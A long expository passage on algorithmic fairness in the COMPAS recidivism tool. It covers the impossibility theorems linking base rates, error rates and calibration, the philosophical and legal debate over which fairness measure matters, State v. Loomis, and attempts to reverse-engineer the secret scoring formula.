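ProPublica's counts for Black defendants fit the formula. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1,901/1,795, or 1.059. The second is 805/1,369, or 0.588, and the third is 1,369/1,901, or 0.720. Their product is 0.448, matching the 44.8 per cent false positive rate that ProPublica reported.

Northpointe's standard for labels is predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values across groups. ProPublica's is error-rate balance, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates. A group's false positive rate is determined by its base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate. If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless both are zero.

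The equation follows from how the measures are defined, so it would still hold if more reoffending went unrecorded in one group than in the other, a possibility that Chouldechova raises.

### How much of the Broward gap the base rates explain

Suppose COMPAS had given both groups a predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.35. Each group's false positive rate would then equal its odds of reoffending multiplied by 0.416, a factor determined by those two values. The recorded base rates of 0.514 for Black defendants and 0.394 for white defendants correspond to odds of 1.058 and 0.650. The false positive rates would therefore have to be about 44 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants.

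The real false positive rates were 44.8 per cent for Black defendants and 23.5 per cent for white defendants, so the real gap was somewhat larger. The Black rate was 1.91 times the white rate, and the difference in base rates alone would make it 1.63 times. COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders higher-risk, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and that label was right slightly more often for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. Barenstein's correction to the data raises the part due to base rates from 1.63 to 1.73.

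Chouldechova also found that the false positive gap persisted among defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because the identity also applies within each of those subgroups. If Black defendants with no priors are still rearrested more often than white defendants with no priors, at least one of the fairness measures must still differ between the two groups.

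A designer could remove the false positive gap of 17 or 21 points by giving up equality on another measure. The table shows what the identity would require of the third measure for Black defendants if their other two matched the actual figures for white defendants.

| | Predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, actual | 59 | 48 | 23 |
| Black, actual | 63 | 28 | 45 |
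| Black, matching predictive value and false positives | 59 | 68 | 23 |
| Black, matching predictive value and false negatives | 59 | 48 | 38 |
| Black, matching both error rates | 70 | 48 | 23 |

The third row is a strange target, because a cutoff of 8 for Black defendants would make both error rates lower. About 16 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend would be labelled higher risk, and the tool would miss a little over 60 per cent of those who did. This cutoff fails to match the row only because the label would be right about 70 per cent of the time, more often than for white defendants, which violates predictive parity.

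Chouldechova thinks the approach in the last row may be preferable, at least in some cases. One way to do this is to use different cutoffs for different groups. A judge would then have to accept that the same label meant a 70 per cent chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 59 per cent for a white one.

To see what the error rates could mean for defendants, Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to people labelled higher risk and the minimum to everyone else. If those penalties were 12 months apart, the actual Broward error rates would make Black defendants' sentences longer than white defendants' by an average of 2.6 months among those who did not reoffend and 2.4 months among those who did. With the error rates in the third row of the table, the disparity among non-reoffenders would disappear, but white reoffenders would serve an average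 of 2.4 months more than Black reoffenders.

### The theorem for scores

Moving the cutoff does not get around the problem, and neither does abandoning cutoffs altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate a probability, such as 0.3 for a 30 per cent chance of reoffending. They defined three conditions:

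- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Without calibration, a judge predicting reoffending would have reason to treat the same score differently depending on race. The two balance conditions extend ProPublica's error rates to scores and express the idea that people who go on to behave alike should be scored alike. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

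If ten people score 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and if the score is calibrated, three of them reoffend. The same is true at every score, so the scores in each group must add up to its number of reoffenders. If 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 40 in another, the scores must total 50 in the first and 40 in the second.

Suppose that reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups. In the first group they account for 30 of the 50 points, which leaves 20 points for the 50 people who did not reoffend, an average of 0.40. In the second group they account for 24 of the 40 points, which leaves 16 for 60 people, an average of 0.27, so balance for the negative class fails. A better score narrows the gap. If reoffenders averaged 0.9, the other averages would be 0.10 and 0.07. The gap closes completely only when reoffenders average 1, because that leaves no points for anyone else.

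Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different values of p can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means prediction is perfect.

If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, though it would be useless for distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people. A more informative score might also meet them, but equal base rates don't guarantee it.

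The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a formula, whether or not either takes race into account. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up, so their theorem does not support either Northpointe's preference for calibration or ProPublica's preference for equal error rates. Failing one of the conditions is weak evidence that a tool's designers were careless, because the theorem implies that any realistic alternative would fail one too.

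Chouldechova divides scores at a threshold and compares the shares of people on either side, while Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores. A calibrated score can also lack predictive parity when the groups are distributed differently across the scores above the threshold, as they were in Broward County.

Chouldechova's setting also allows an exception that the theorem for scores does not. Suppose a tool labels people higher risk only when they are certain to reoffend, and it misses half of the reoffenders in each group. Predictive value is 100 per cent for both groups, and each error rate is the same across groups, even though the tool is far from perfect. It fails the calibration condition because people labelled low risk would reoffend more often in the group with the higher base rate.

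COMPAS deciles are ranks, so they do not meet Kleinberg and colleagues' definition of a calibrated score until someone converts each decile into a probability. Matsui Smola and Smola proved a version of the result that needs no conversion. It uses two conditions. The first is that a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. The second is that reoffenders' scores are distributed identically across groups, and so are non-reoffenders' scores. When the groups' base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can meet both conditions. They also considered a third condition, that each group as a whole has the same distribution of scores. With unequal base rates, no score can meet both the first and third conditions, and a score that meets the second and third has no predictive value.

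### How nearly the conditions can hold

Few people would object to a tool because its error rates differed by one percentage point. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This result describes what happens as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, so it does not give the size of the other gaps in a county where base rates differ by 12 points.

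Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of the two error rates and the predictive value that satisfy Chouldechova's identity when the groups may differ by a small margin on each. With a margin of five percentage points, they found many combinations for base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes 20. They then examined 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race, from five datasets on subjects including school tests, loans and diabetes. In 29 of them, they could select a list of people that kept the gaps in all three measures within the margin.

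However, Bell and colleagues built those lists using the actual outcomes. Their experiment shows that suitable lists exist, but finding one before anyone knows who will reoffend is much harder. They leave open how to train a model to do that.

They did not test COMPAS, but the Broward base rates can go into the same equation. Suppose the predictive values were 63 per cent for Black defendants and 58 per cent for white defendants, with false negative rates of 55 and 50 per cent. The false positive rates would then be about 28 and 24 per cent, so every gap would be within five points. However, the tool would miss 55 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from the actual 28 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of a false negative compares with that of a false positive.

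A designer who gives up predictive parity can bring the groups' error rates much closer together. Matsui Smola and Smola derived a minimum for the sum of two gaps, one in the share of each group that gets the label and the other in whichever error rate differs more between the groups. For a label about as informative as the one in Broward County, the minimum is between 3 and 4 percentage points. The actual sum was about 45 points, 24 from the share labelled and 21 from false positives, so by this standard COMPAS's disparities were many times larger than the base rates required.

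Matsui Smola and Smola also tested their result on models they trained on the COMPAS data and two income datasets. They allowed a different, partly random cutoff for each group. Making the error rates equal reduced predictive performance only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, instead required the reoffending rate to be the same across groups, both among people labelled higher risk and among people labelled low risk. They then looked for the most accurate rule that meets this requirement. On the COMPAS data, the rule labels Black defendants higher risk if they score 5 or more. No single cutoff works for white defendants, so the rule has to assign some of their labels at random.

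That requirement can make the error-rate gap much worse. If Black defendants kept their actual labels, ProPublica's counts imply that only about 16 per cent of white defendants could be labelled higher risk, compared with the 35 per cent who were. The white false positive rate would fall to about 10 per cent, while the rate for Black defendants would stay at 45 per cent. Benger and Ligett's own rule would give somewhat different numbers, because they estimated the risk at each score from both races combined. They also provide a method for finding which of the rules that meet their requirement comes closest to equal error rates.

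More accurate predictions can also reduce unfairness more generally. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) adds up the differences between groups in what a score means and in the average score of people with the same outcome. The weights in this sum depend on how many people in each group are affected. If the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, the total, called the "unfairness budget", equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are represented among reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

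When the version for labels is applied to ProPublica's counts, about 56 per cent of the total comes from unequal error rates. The other 44 per cent comes from racial differences in how often defendants with the same label reoffended, mostly because Black defendants labelled low risk reoffended more often than white defendants labelled low risk. The split depends on the mathematical weights, so it does not measure which harm is worse.

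Elzayn and Goldin trained a series of models on the COMPAS data and found that total disparity fell as the models became more accurate. Standard methods for making predictions fairer tended to reduce one kind of disparity but increase another and raise the total. However, disparities in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a smaller total does not ensure that every disparity is smaller.

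The conflict also depends on recording the outcome as yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example with an outcome measured on a continuous scale, in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced for two groups with different average outcomes. The example relies on special assumptions, and they identify other conditions under which such a score is again impossible.

Base rates might change if people respond to how a tool treats them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that predictive parity and error-rate balance can then both hold, even when the groups differ in the costs they face and the information available about them. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect label with some false positives could satisfy both measures only if the groups ended up with equal base rates. The proof shows that this outcome is possible in a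 model of behaviour, but it does not show that a court could bring it about.

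## Which measure shows unfairness

The impossibility proofs imply that COMPAS had to fail at least one fairness measure in Broward County, but not that the failure was unfair. Whether it was unfair depends on a moral argument about what defendants are owed. There is such an argument for ProPublica's measure and another for Northpointe's, but both have counterexamples.

### The case for equal error rates

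ProPublica focused on defendants who did not reoffend. They could lose their liberty because of a higher-risk label, though nothing they did after the assessment justified it. ProPublica argued that if a tool has to make such mistakes, it should make them equally often for each race. COMPAS made them almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, so ProPublica concluded that it was unfair to Black defendants.

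Much of this argument depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose ten defendants each have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and are labelled higher-risk, and four of them don't reoffend. Those four count as false positives two years later, even though the label was correct at the time and no judge could have told them apart from the other six. A group can therefore have a high false positive rate because many of its members had a high risk, even if no one's score was wrong.

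Hellman (2020), a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mainly concerns what the judge does. For example, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the verdicts differ because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one, while the two possible errors in a civil case are about equally bad.

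If courts used the criminal standard of proof for white defendants and the civil standard for Black defendants, that would be discrimination. Hellman concludes that a fair tool must weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for each race, and suggests comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, that ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

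However, Hellman concedes that this ratio is not a direct test of how a tool weighs errors, because it also depends on who gets scored. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted would be very different from the ratio among people arrested on strong evidence, even if the court used the same standard of proof for both groups.

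Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for officials to check whether arrest data exaggerate one group's offending, and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. For example, people who attended bad schools may leave early, and leaving early may predict reoffending. A formula that uses education would then give them higher risk scores because the state gave them bad schools, even if its predictions were accurate. This is a serious objection to some uses of risk scores, but it would apply equally to a tool whose error rates matched.

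### The case for calibration

Northpointe argued that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance for white defendants and a 40 per cent chance for Black defendants. A judge who treated every 7 alike would jail Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. In Broward County, a 7 meant about a 60 per cent chance for both groups, so a judge could use the score to hold everyone to the same standard.

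Hellman doubts that unequal accuracy is always unfair to the group with the less accurate scores, because the direction of the errors matters more than their number. An exam might measure women's knowledge better than men's, but if its errors mostly give good grades to unprepared men, men as a group have little to complain about.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defended calibration with an example about coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). People are divided between two rooms, and each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. Nobody could predict better or treat people more equally. The table applies the example to two rooms of 100 people, with invented numbers.

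| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 50 coins at 80%, 50 at 20% | 50 coins at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

Both error rates are twice as high in room B, although the base rates are the same and the predictor used the same rule in both rooms. The rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to even, which makes their results harder to predict. Hedden concluded that equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness. The example also counts against predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used for labels, since a prediction of heads is right more often in room A. It does not count against calibration, because a coin marked 60 per cent lands heads 60 per cent of the time in either room.

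In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data and applied one cutoff to everyone, set to detain the riskiest 30 per cent of defendants. It would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. More Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because they had more prior arrests.

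In "People Are Not Coins," Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) replied to Hedden that a coin's marking describes that particular coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people who resemble the defendant. Error rates could therefore matter for predictions about people even if they don't matter for coins. Benjamin Eva (2022) proposed a different criterion, under which the gap between two groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates.

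The first reply seems right about where the example is unrealistic. A coin's marking fully states its chances, but a risk score depends on which facts about a defendant someone chose to include. The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfair treatment, but it cannot show that this happened in Broward County.

### How a calibrated score can discriminate

A dishonest official could exploit that choice of facts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine one who wants to release every white defendant but must detain anyone, of either race, with at least a 30 per cent chance of reoffending. In each group, 20 per cent of people reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 per cent.

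Suppose there are 100 defendants of each race. Of the Black defendants, 40 score 10 per cent, 40 score 20 per cent and 20 score 40 per cent. The official detains the 20 with the highest scores, 12 of whom would not have reoffended. He detains no white defendants, although 20 of them may be just as dangerous. The scores are still calibrated, because 20 per cent of the people who score 20 per cent reoffend, whatever their race.

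Lenders once used a similar method, called redlining, to avoid lending to minority applicants. They judged people by their neighbourhood and ignored facts that would have shown some to be good borrowers. In both cases the discrimination comes from leaving out information, and a calibration test can't detect it.

Error rates reveal a problem here, since the official detains 12 of the 80 Black defendants who would not have reoffended and none of the white ones. But error rates also differed between the rooms of coins, where nobody did anything wrong. An auditor can't tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether the risks within a group really are similar or someone has hidden the differences. To find out, the auditor has to know what information was available and what went into the score.

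Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that the makers of risk scores had deliberately left out information, but carelessness could have the same effect. The researchers' own model predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73.

### Different cutoffs for different races

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also worked out the best detention rule for a county that wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, assuming that all violent crimes are equally bad and every detention has the same cost. They proved that, without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone above a single level of risk. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule generally has a separate cutoff for each race, such as 10 per cent for white defendants and 20 per cent for Black defendants.

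Separate cutoffs usually can't equalise false negative rates as well, because moving a group's cutoff changes both of its error rates. To equalise both, the county generally has to make some decisions at random. For instance, in the group whose behaviour is easier to predict, it could release a random share of the people above the cutoff and detain a random share of those below it, until that group's error rates are as high as the other's. Two defendants of the same race with the same score could then get different decisions by chance.

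Separate cutoffs also raise a problem under the US Constitution. With the cutoffs above, a county would jail a white defendant with a 15 per cent risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires the state to show that it needs the racial classification to achieve a compelling purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer a single cutoff.

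Hellman agrees that the law rules out separate cutoffs but thinks it may allow race to be used earlier, in calculating the scores. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending well for white defendants and poorly for Black defendants. A formula that uses race could count housing only for white defendants, and the same cutoff could still apply to everyone. More accurate scores would reduce errors in both groups and tend to narrow the gap between their error rates. Hellman presents this reading of the law as plausible but not settled, and many developers avoid using race at all because they assume the law forbids it.

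### The estimated cost to public safety

To equalise false positive rates, a county might detain white defendants whose risk of a violent offence is above 10 per cent and Black defendants whose risk is above 20 per cent. It would then hold some white defendants with a 12 per cent risk while releasing some Black defendants with an 18 per cent risk. Swapping them would prevent more violence without detaining more people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure the loss in public safety from equal false positive rates as the violence that such swaps would have prevented.

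They estimated this loss for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. In every version the county detains 30 per cent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. They fitted the model and cutoffs to 70 per cent of the data, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table compares each requirement with the rule based only on safety.

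| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for each race | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

These increases are relative. If 60 of every 1,000 released defendants would otherwise be arrested for a violent offence, a 7 per cent increase would mean about four more people arrested. Whether equal false positive rates justify that increase is a moral question.

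The comparison also uses an ideal rule that no county follows. Broward judges saw COMPAS scores but did not have to detain everyone above a cutoff. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) objects that the argument about public safety equates an algorithm's accuracy with safety itself, when a score is only one step towards a judge's decision. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) criticises most definitions of fairness for reflecting the interests of whoever makes the decision. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change people's welfare. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children.

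Some of the victims of the extra violence would also be Black. Aziz Huq, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has argued elsewhere that a fair assessment should count the effects on everyone in a minority group, including potential victims of crime. Hellman replies with another exam example, in which many well-prepared men get poor grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that does not make it fair to the men who took it.

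Her analogy is weaker than it looks, because people have a much stronger claim to protection from violence than to weak competition for jobs. But it does show that a policy can be unfair to the people it scores and still be the best one available for their community.

### The challenge to the cost estimate

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that making risk scores fairer need not reduce public safety. Counties want to prevent crime, but researchers measure it by counting arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the accuracy a fairer model loses is accuracy at predicting biased arrests rather than crime.

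They first tried to measure how much race affects COMPAS scores. They took 60,789 scores from ProPublica's files, covering recidivism, violence and missed court dates, and compared Black people with everyone else in several ways:

- **Weighting:** they gave more weight to people whose characteristics were rare in their group, so that the two groups had similar characteristics overall.
- **Matching:** they compared Black people with similar people in the other group and discarded those who had no close match.
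- **Causal forest:** a machine-learning program repeatedly split the data into sets of similar people and compared the scores within each set.

The estimates ranged from 12 to 19 per cent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret this as how much higher Black people's scores are, all else being equal, and conclude that race causes higher scores. That conclusion requires the data to include everything else that affects the scores and differs by race.

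The article says that the comparisons control for criminal history, but its list of variables has no count of prior arrests, no age at first arrest and no current charge. The list is mainly sex, year of birth, marital status, language, agency, and legal and custody status. Since COMPAS does not use race, any remaining gap must come from inputs that the comparison left out, and criminal history is the obvious candidate. Unequal policing may have shaped those inputs, but we can't tell from the 12 to 19 per cent figure how much of the gap it explains.

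The list also includes each person's recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the scores, so holding it constant could hide part of a racial gap. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the results table gives estimates of 0.12 to 0.19 without a unit. The article describes the outcome as a score from 1 to 10. If the estimates are in points on that scale, they amount to only 3 to 5 per cent of the average score of 3.6.

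Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that AI makes the bias worse. In their data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label. In the predictions of a standard model trained on that data, they were 2.66 times as likely. Both figures fail the "80 per cent rule", a common test that compares groups' rates of favourable outcomes, although *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that failing it does not legally establish discrimination.

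However, their model learned to predict COMPAS's labels, not arrests. A model that always picks the most likely label tends to exaggerate differences. If 60 per cent of people with a certain profile have a high-risk label, the model will give that label to all of them. This is a good reason not to train a new tool on the output of an old one, but it does not show that COMPAS amplified the bias in arrest records.

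For their second study, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model until it labelled nearly equal shares of Black and other people high risk. Its accuracy in reproducing COMPAS's labels for Black people fell from 76 to 53 per cent. They then compared its predictions with whether people reoffended within two years, using a version of ProPublica's data that corrected the error Barenstein had found. Among Black people who did not reoffend, the number labelled high risk fell from 63 to 2.

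The model achieved this by labelling about 98 per cent of both groups low risk, according to the article's counts. That included 250 of the 262 Black people who reoffended. A county could get almost the same result without the tool by treating everyone as low risk. That might be a good policy, but the result is not comparable with the 2017 estimate, which kept the number of people detained constant.

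A second version, designed to equalise error rates, was less extreme. The share of Black non-reoffenders labelled high risk fell from 27 to 8 per cent, while the share of Black reoffenders labelled low risk rose from 24 to 51 per cent. Neither version includes an estimate of how much crime would result.

The claim that fairness does not reduce public safety is therefore conditional. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that safety does not suffer if the adjustment corrects for no more than the racial bias in arrests. This is reasonable, but they did not measure how biased the relevant arrests were or show that their adjustments stayed within that limit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had tried to reduce the effect of this bias by counting only violent offences, for which they considered arrest data more reliable. Their 7 per cent is a usable estimate of how much recorded violence would rise. The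 rise in actual violence could be smaller, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a stronger argument when they point out that several models can often predict equally well but differ in how they affect each race. A county could reduce a disparity without losing accuracy by choosing a better model from among them. They also argue that their methods avoid the constitutional problem because the methods do not classify defendants by race. But the 2017 theorem implies that a rule that equalises false positive rates without separate cutoffs will usually prevent less recorded violence than the best rule with separate cutoffs.

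### Prediction from an unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that the problem is prediction itself. Anyone who predicts crime has to rely on the past, and in the United States past arrests and past offending both reflect racial inequality. A tool that finds patterns in that past will reproduce that inequality, and so will a judge who relies on experience. Choosing a different fairness measure changes who bears the consequences but doesn't remove the inequality.

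Mayson thinks courts can still use risk assessment, but that the state should first decide which risks are serious enough to matter. Some of those risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and they should not justify coercion. Where courts can measure a risk reliably, they should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. If a high score led to help with housing or drug treatment, a high false positive rate among Black defendants would be much less worrying.

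Hellman agrees but expects practical and political obstacles. Some of the harm from errors would also shift to white defendants. In Broward County, COMPAS gave low-risk labels to a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders, so if a high score were the way to get help, white defendants who needed it would be more likely to miss out.

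## What outsiders have learned about the secret formula

A calibration test can't show whether a tool ignores relevant facts about some defendants. To find that out, an auditor has to know how the tool calculates a score, but Northpointe has kept the weights in COMPAS secret from researchers and from defendants, who have more to lose. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Gersen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a company executive who defended the secrecy by calling the algorithms "a core piece of our business".

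### The Loomis case

In February 2013 Wisconsin police found Eric Loomis driving a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge considered the score along with his criminal record before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that the sentence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not challenge the formula's accuracy while it was secret. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

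The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that a judge may consider a score from a secret formula if the score is only one of many factors and does not determine the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind his score, since they came from public records and his own answers. It allowed the formula to use sex because this made the predictions more accurate.

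The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores describe groups of similar people and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
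- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Wisconsin had switched to its own norm groups that January, but the switch did not test whether people with higher ranks reoffended more often.

A judge can learn from the warnings to be cautious, but not how far to discount a score. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, pointed out that the court relied on the judge's discretion even though the judge understands the formula no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues explain that a judge who doesn't know how much a defendant's age or record contributed to a score can't easily tell how much to adjust it for something the formula leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

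The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it. A Michigan appeals court reached a similar conclusion about COMPAS in 2019. A later federal lawsuit in Wisconsin instead claims that using COMPAS in parole decisions is racial discrimination. According to Brenner and colleagues, the plaintiff alleges that officials knew the tool was biased and would not pay for an upgrade to correct it. In March 2020 the court declined to dismiss the case.

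### Laws on disclosure

Under *Loomis*, defendants get a warning but no access to the formula. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk assessment goes further. It opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, and lets defendants review the data and calculations behind their own scores. Developers can't use trade secrecy to block this in a criminal case. But the law covers only pretrial tools, so a similar law in Wisconsin would not have helped Loomis, who challenged a score used at sentencing.

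Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act classes other AI tools that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk", so their developers must document how the tools work. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it, but the Act does not require developers to publish their weights. The duties for high-risk tools start later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

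### Inferring the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from public records in Broward County. They started from Northpointe's published description, in which age and age at first arrest lower a score and everything else can only raise it. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the minimum on every other scale. If the data include such a person at most ages, a plot of raw score against age will have a clear lower edge that shows the effect of age alone.

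The edge drops steeply among young defendants and then flattens. According to the published formula, it should be a straight line, because each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount. The table gives the lowest scores at several ages, according to the curves Rudin and colleagues fitted.

| Age | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
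| 40 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| 50 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| 60 | −2.8 | −4.4 |

On these curves, a 40-year-old arrested for the first time scores about 1 point lower for general recidivism than a 20-year-old also arrested for the first time. That is about the distance from the bottom of the medium band to the bottom of decile 10 on Northpointe's published cut-points.

The method depends on finding people with the minimum score on every scale, which Rudin and colleagues could only partly check. They had data for all four items in the Criminal Involvement scale and most of those on violence and noncompliance, but none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use. Still, the edges were smooth across a wide range of ages, which would be unlikely if they depended on a few unusual records.

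*Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin partly reconstructed the violent score. They also found that age mattered a great deal. It explained more of the variation than any other factor, and young defendants had nearly twice the score of older ones. COMPAS counts youth only as a risk, while for a judge it can also be a reason for leniency, because a young person may be considered less to blame.

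### Criminal history and race

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and looked for the effect of criminal history in what remained. They found no clear lower edge for the general score when they plotted it against prior charges. Several machine-learning programs also predicted the remainder poorly from the items in the Criminal Involvement scale. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS seems to depend only weakly on criminal history, so it may rely more on answers about work, education or drugs.

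They also tested whether knowing a defendant's race helped to predict the remainder, and it helped very little. The typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 points in the linear model, and by similar amounts in three more flexible models. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If half the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the model's other inputs, accounting for a gap of about 0.22 points between the average scores of Black and other defendants would reduce the error by the same amount. That gap is about the full width of decile 5 on the published cut-points, so it could move many people from one decile to the next. Accounting for it barely improves the predictions because scores vary so much for other reasons. The missing items on work and education could produce such a gap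 even if COMPAS does not use race.

### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

The age curve reveals a problem with ProPublica's regression, which divided defendants into three age bands and treated everyone in a band as the same age. Within the middle band, from 25 to 45, the reconstructed general score falls by almost 0.9 points. Black defendants in Broward County were also younger, with a median age of 27 at assessment, compared with 33 for white defendants. If they were younger within each band too, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

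Rudin and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's regression finding is invalid. They give a good reason to distrust the size of the race coefficient, but they do not show that the coefficient would disappear if the regression used exact ages.

They also reject ProPublica's comparison of error rates. They argue that ProPublica implied a tool could fairly depend on age and criminal record by controlling for them in its regression, yet ignored both when it compared error rates. That doesn't follow, because someone can hold age constant to see what else affects a score without accepting that it is fair to jail people for being young.

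In a simpler and more persuasive test, Rudin and colleagues considered a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are about half the size of COMPAS's, though the rule uses only age. A rule that also uses the number of prior offences has gaps as large as COMPAS's.

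### Scores that look like mistakes

A secret formula also makes it harder to find errors in individual scores. Rudin and colleagues list people in Broward County with serious records and low violent risk scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, and a score of 1. Another, who had earlier been charged with attempted murder, also scored 1 and later faced charges of kidnapping and armed sexual battery. Rudin and colleagues argue that nothing in the published formula could offset such a long record, so scores this low should be impossible unless someone entered the data incorrectly or left something out.

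But the 51-year-old man in Northpointe's own guide also has a long record of violence and a low score. The low scores are less surprising if criminal history has as little effect as Rudin and colleagues concluded. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether any of these scores is a mistake.

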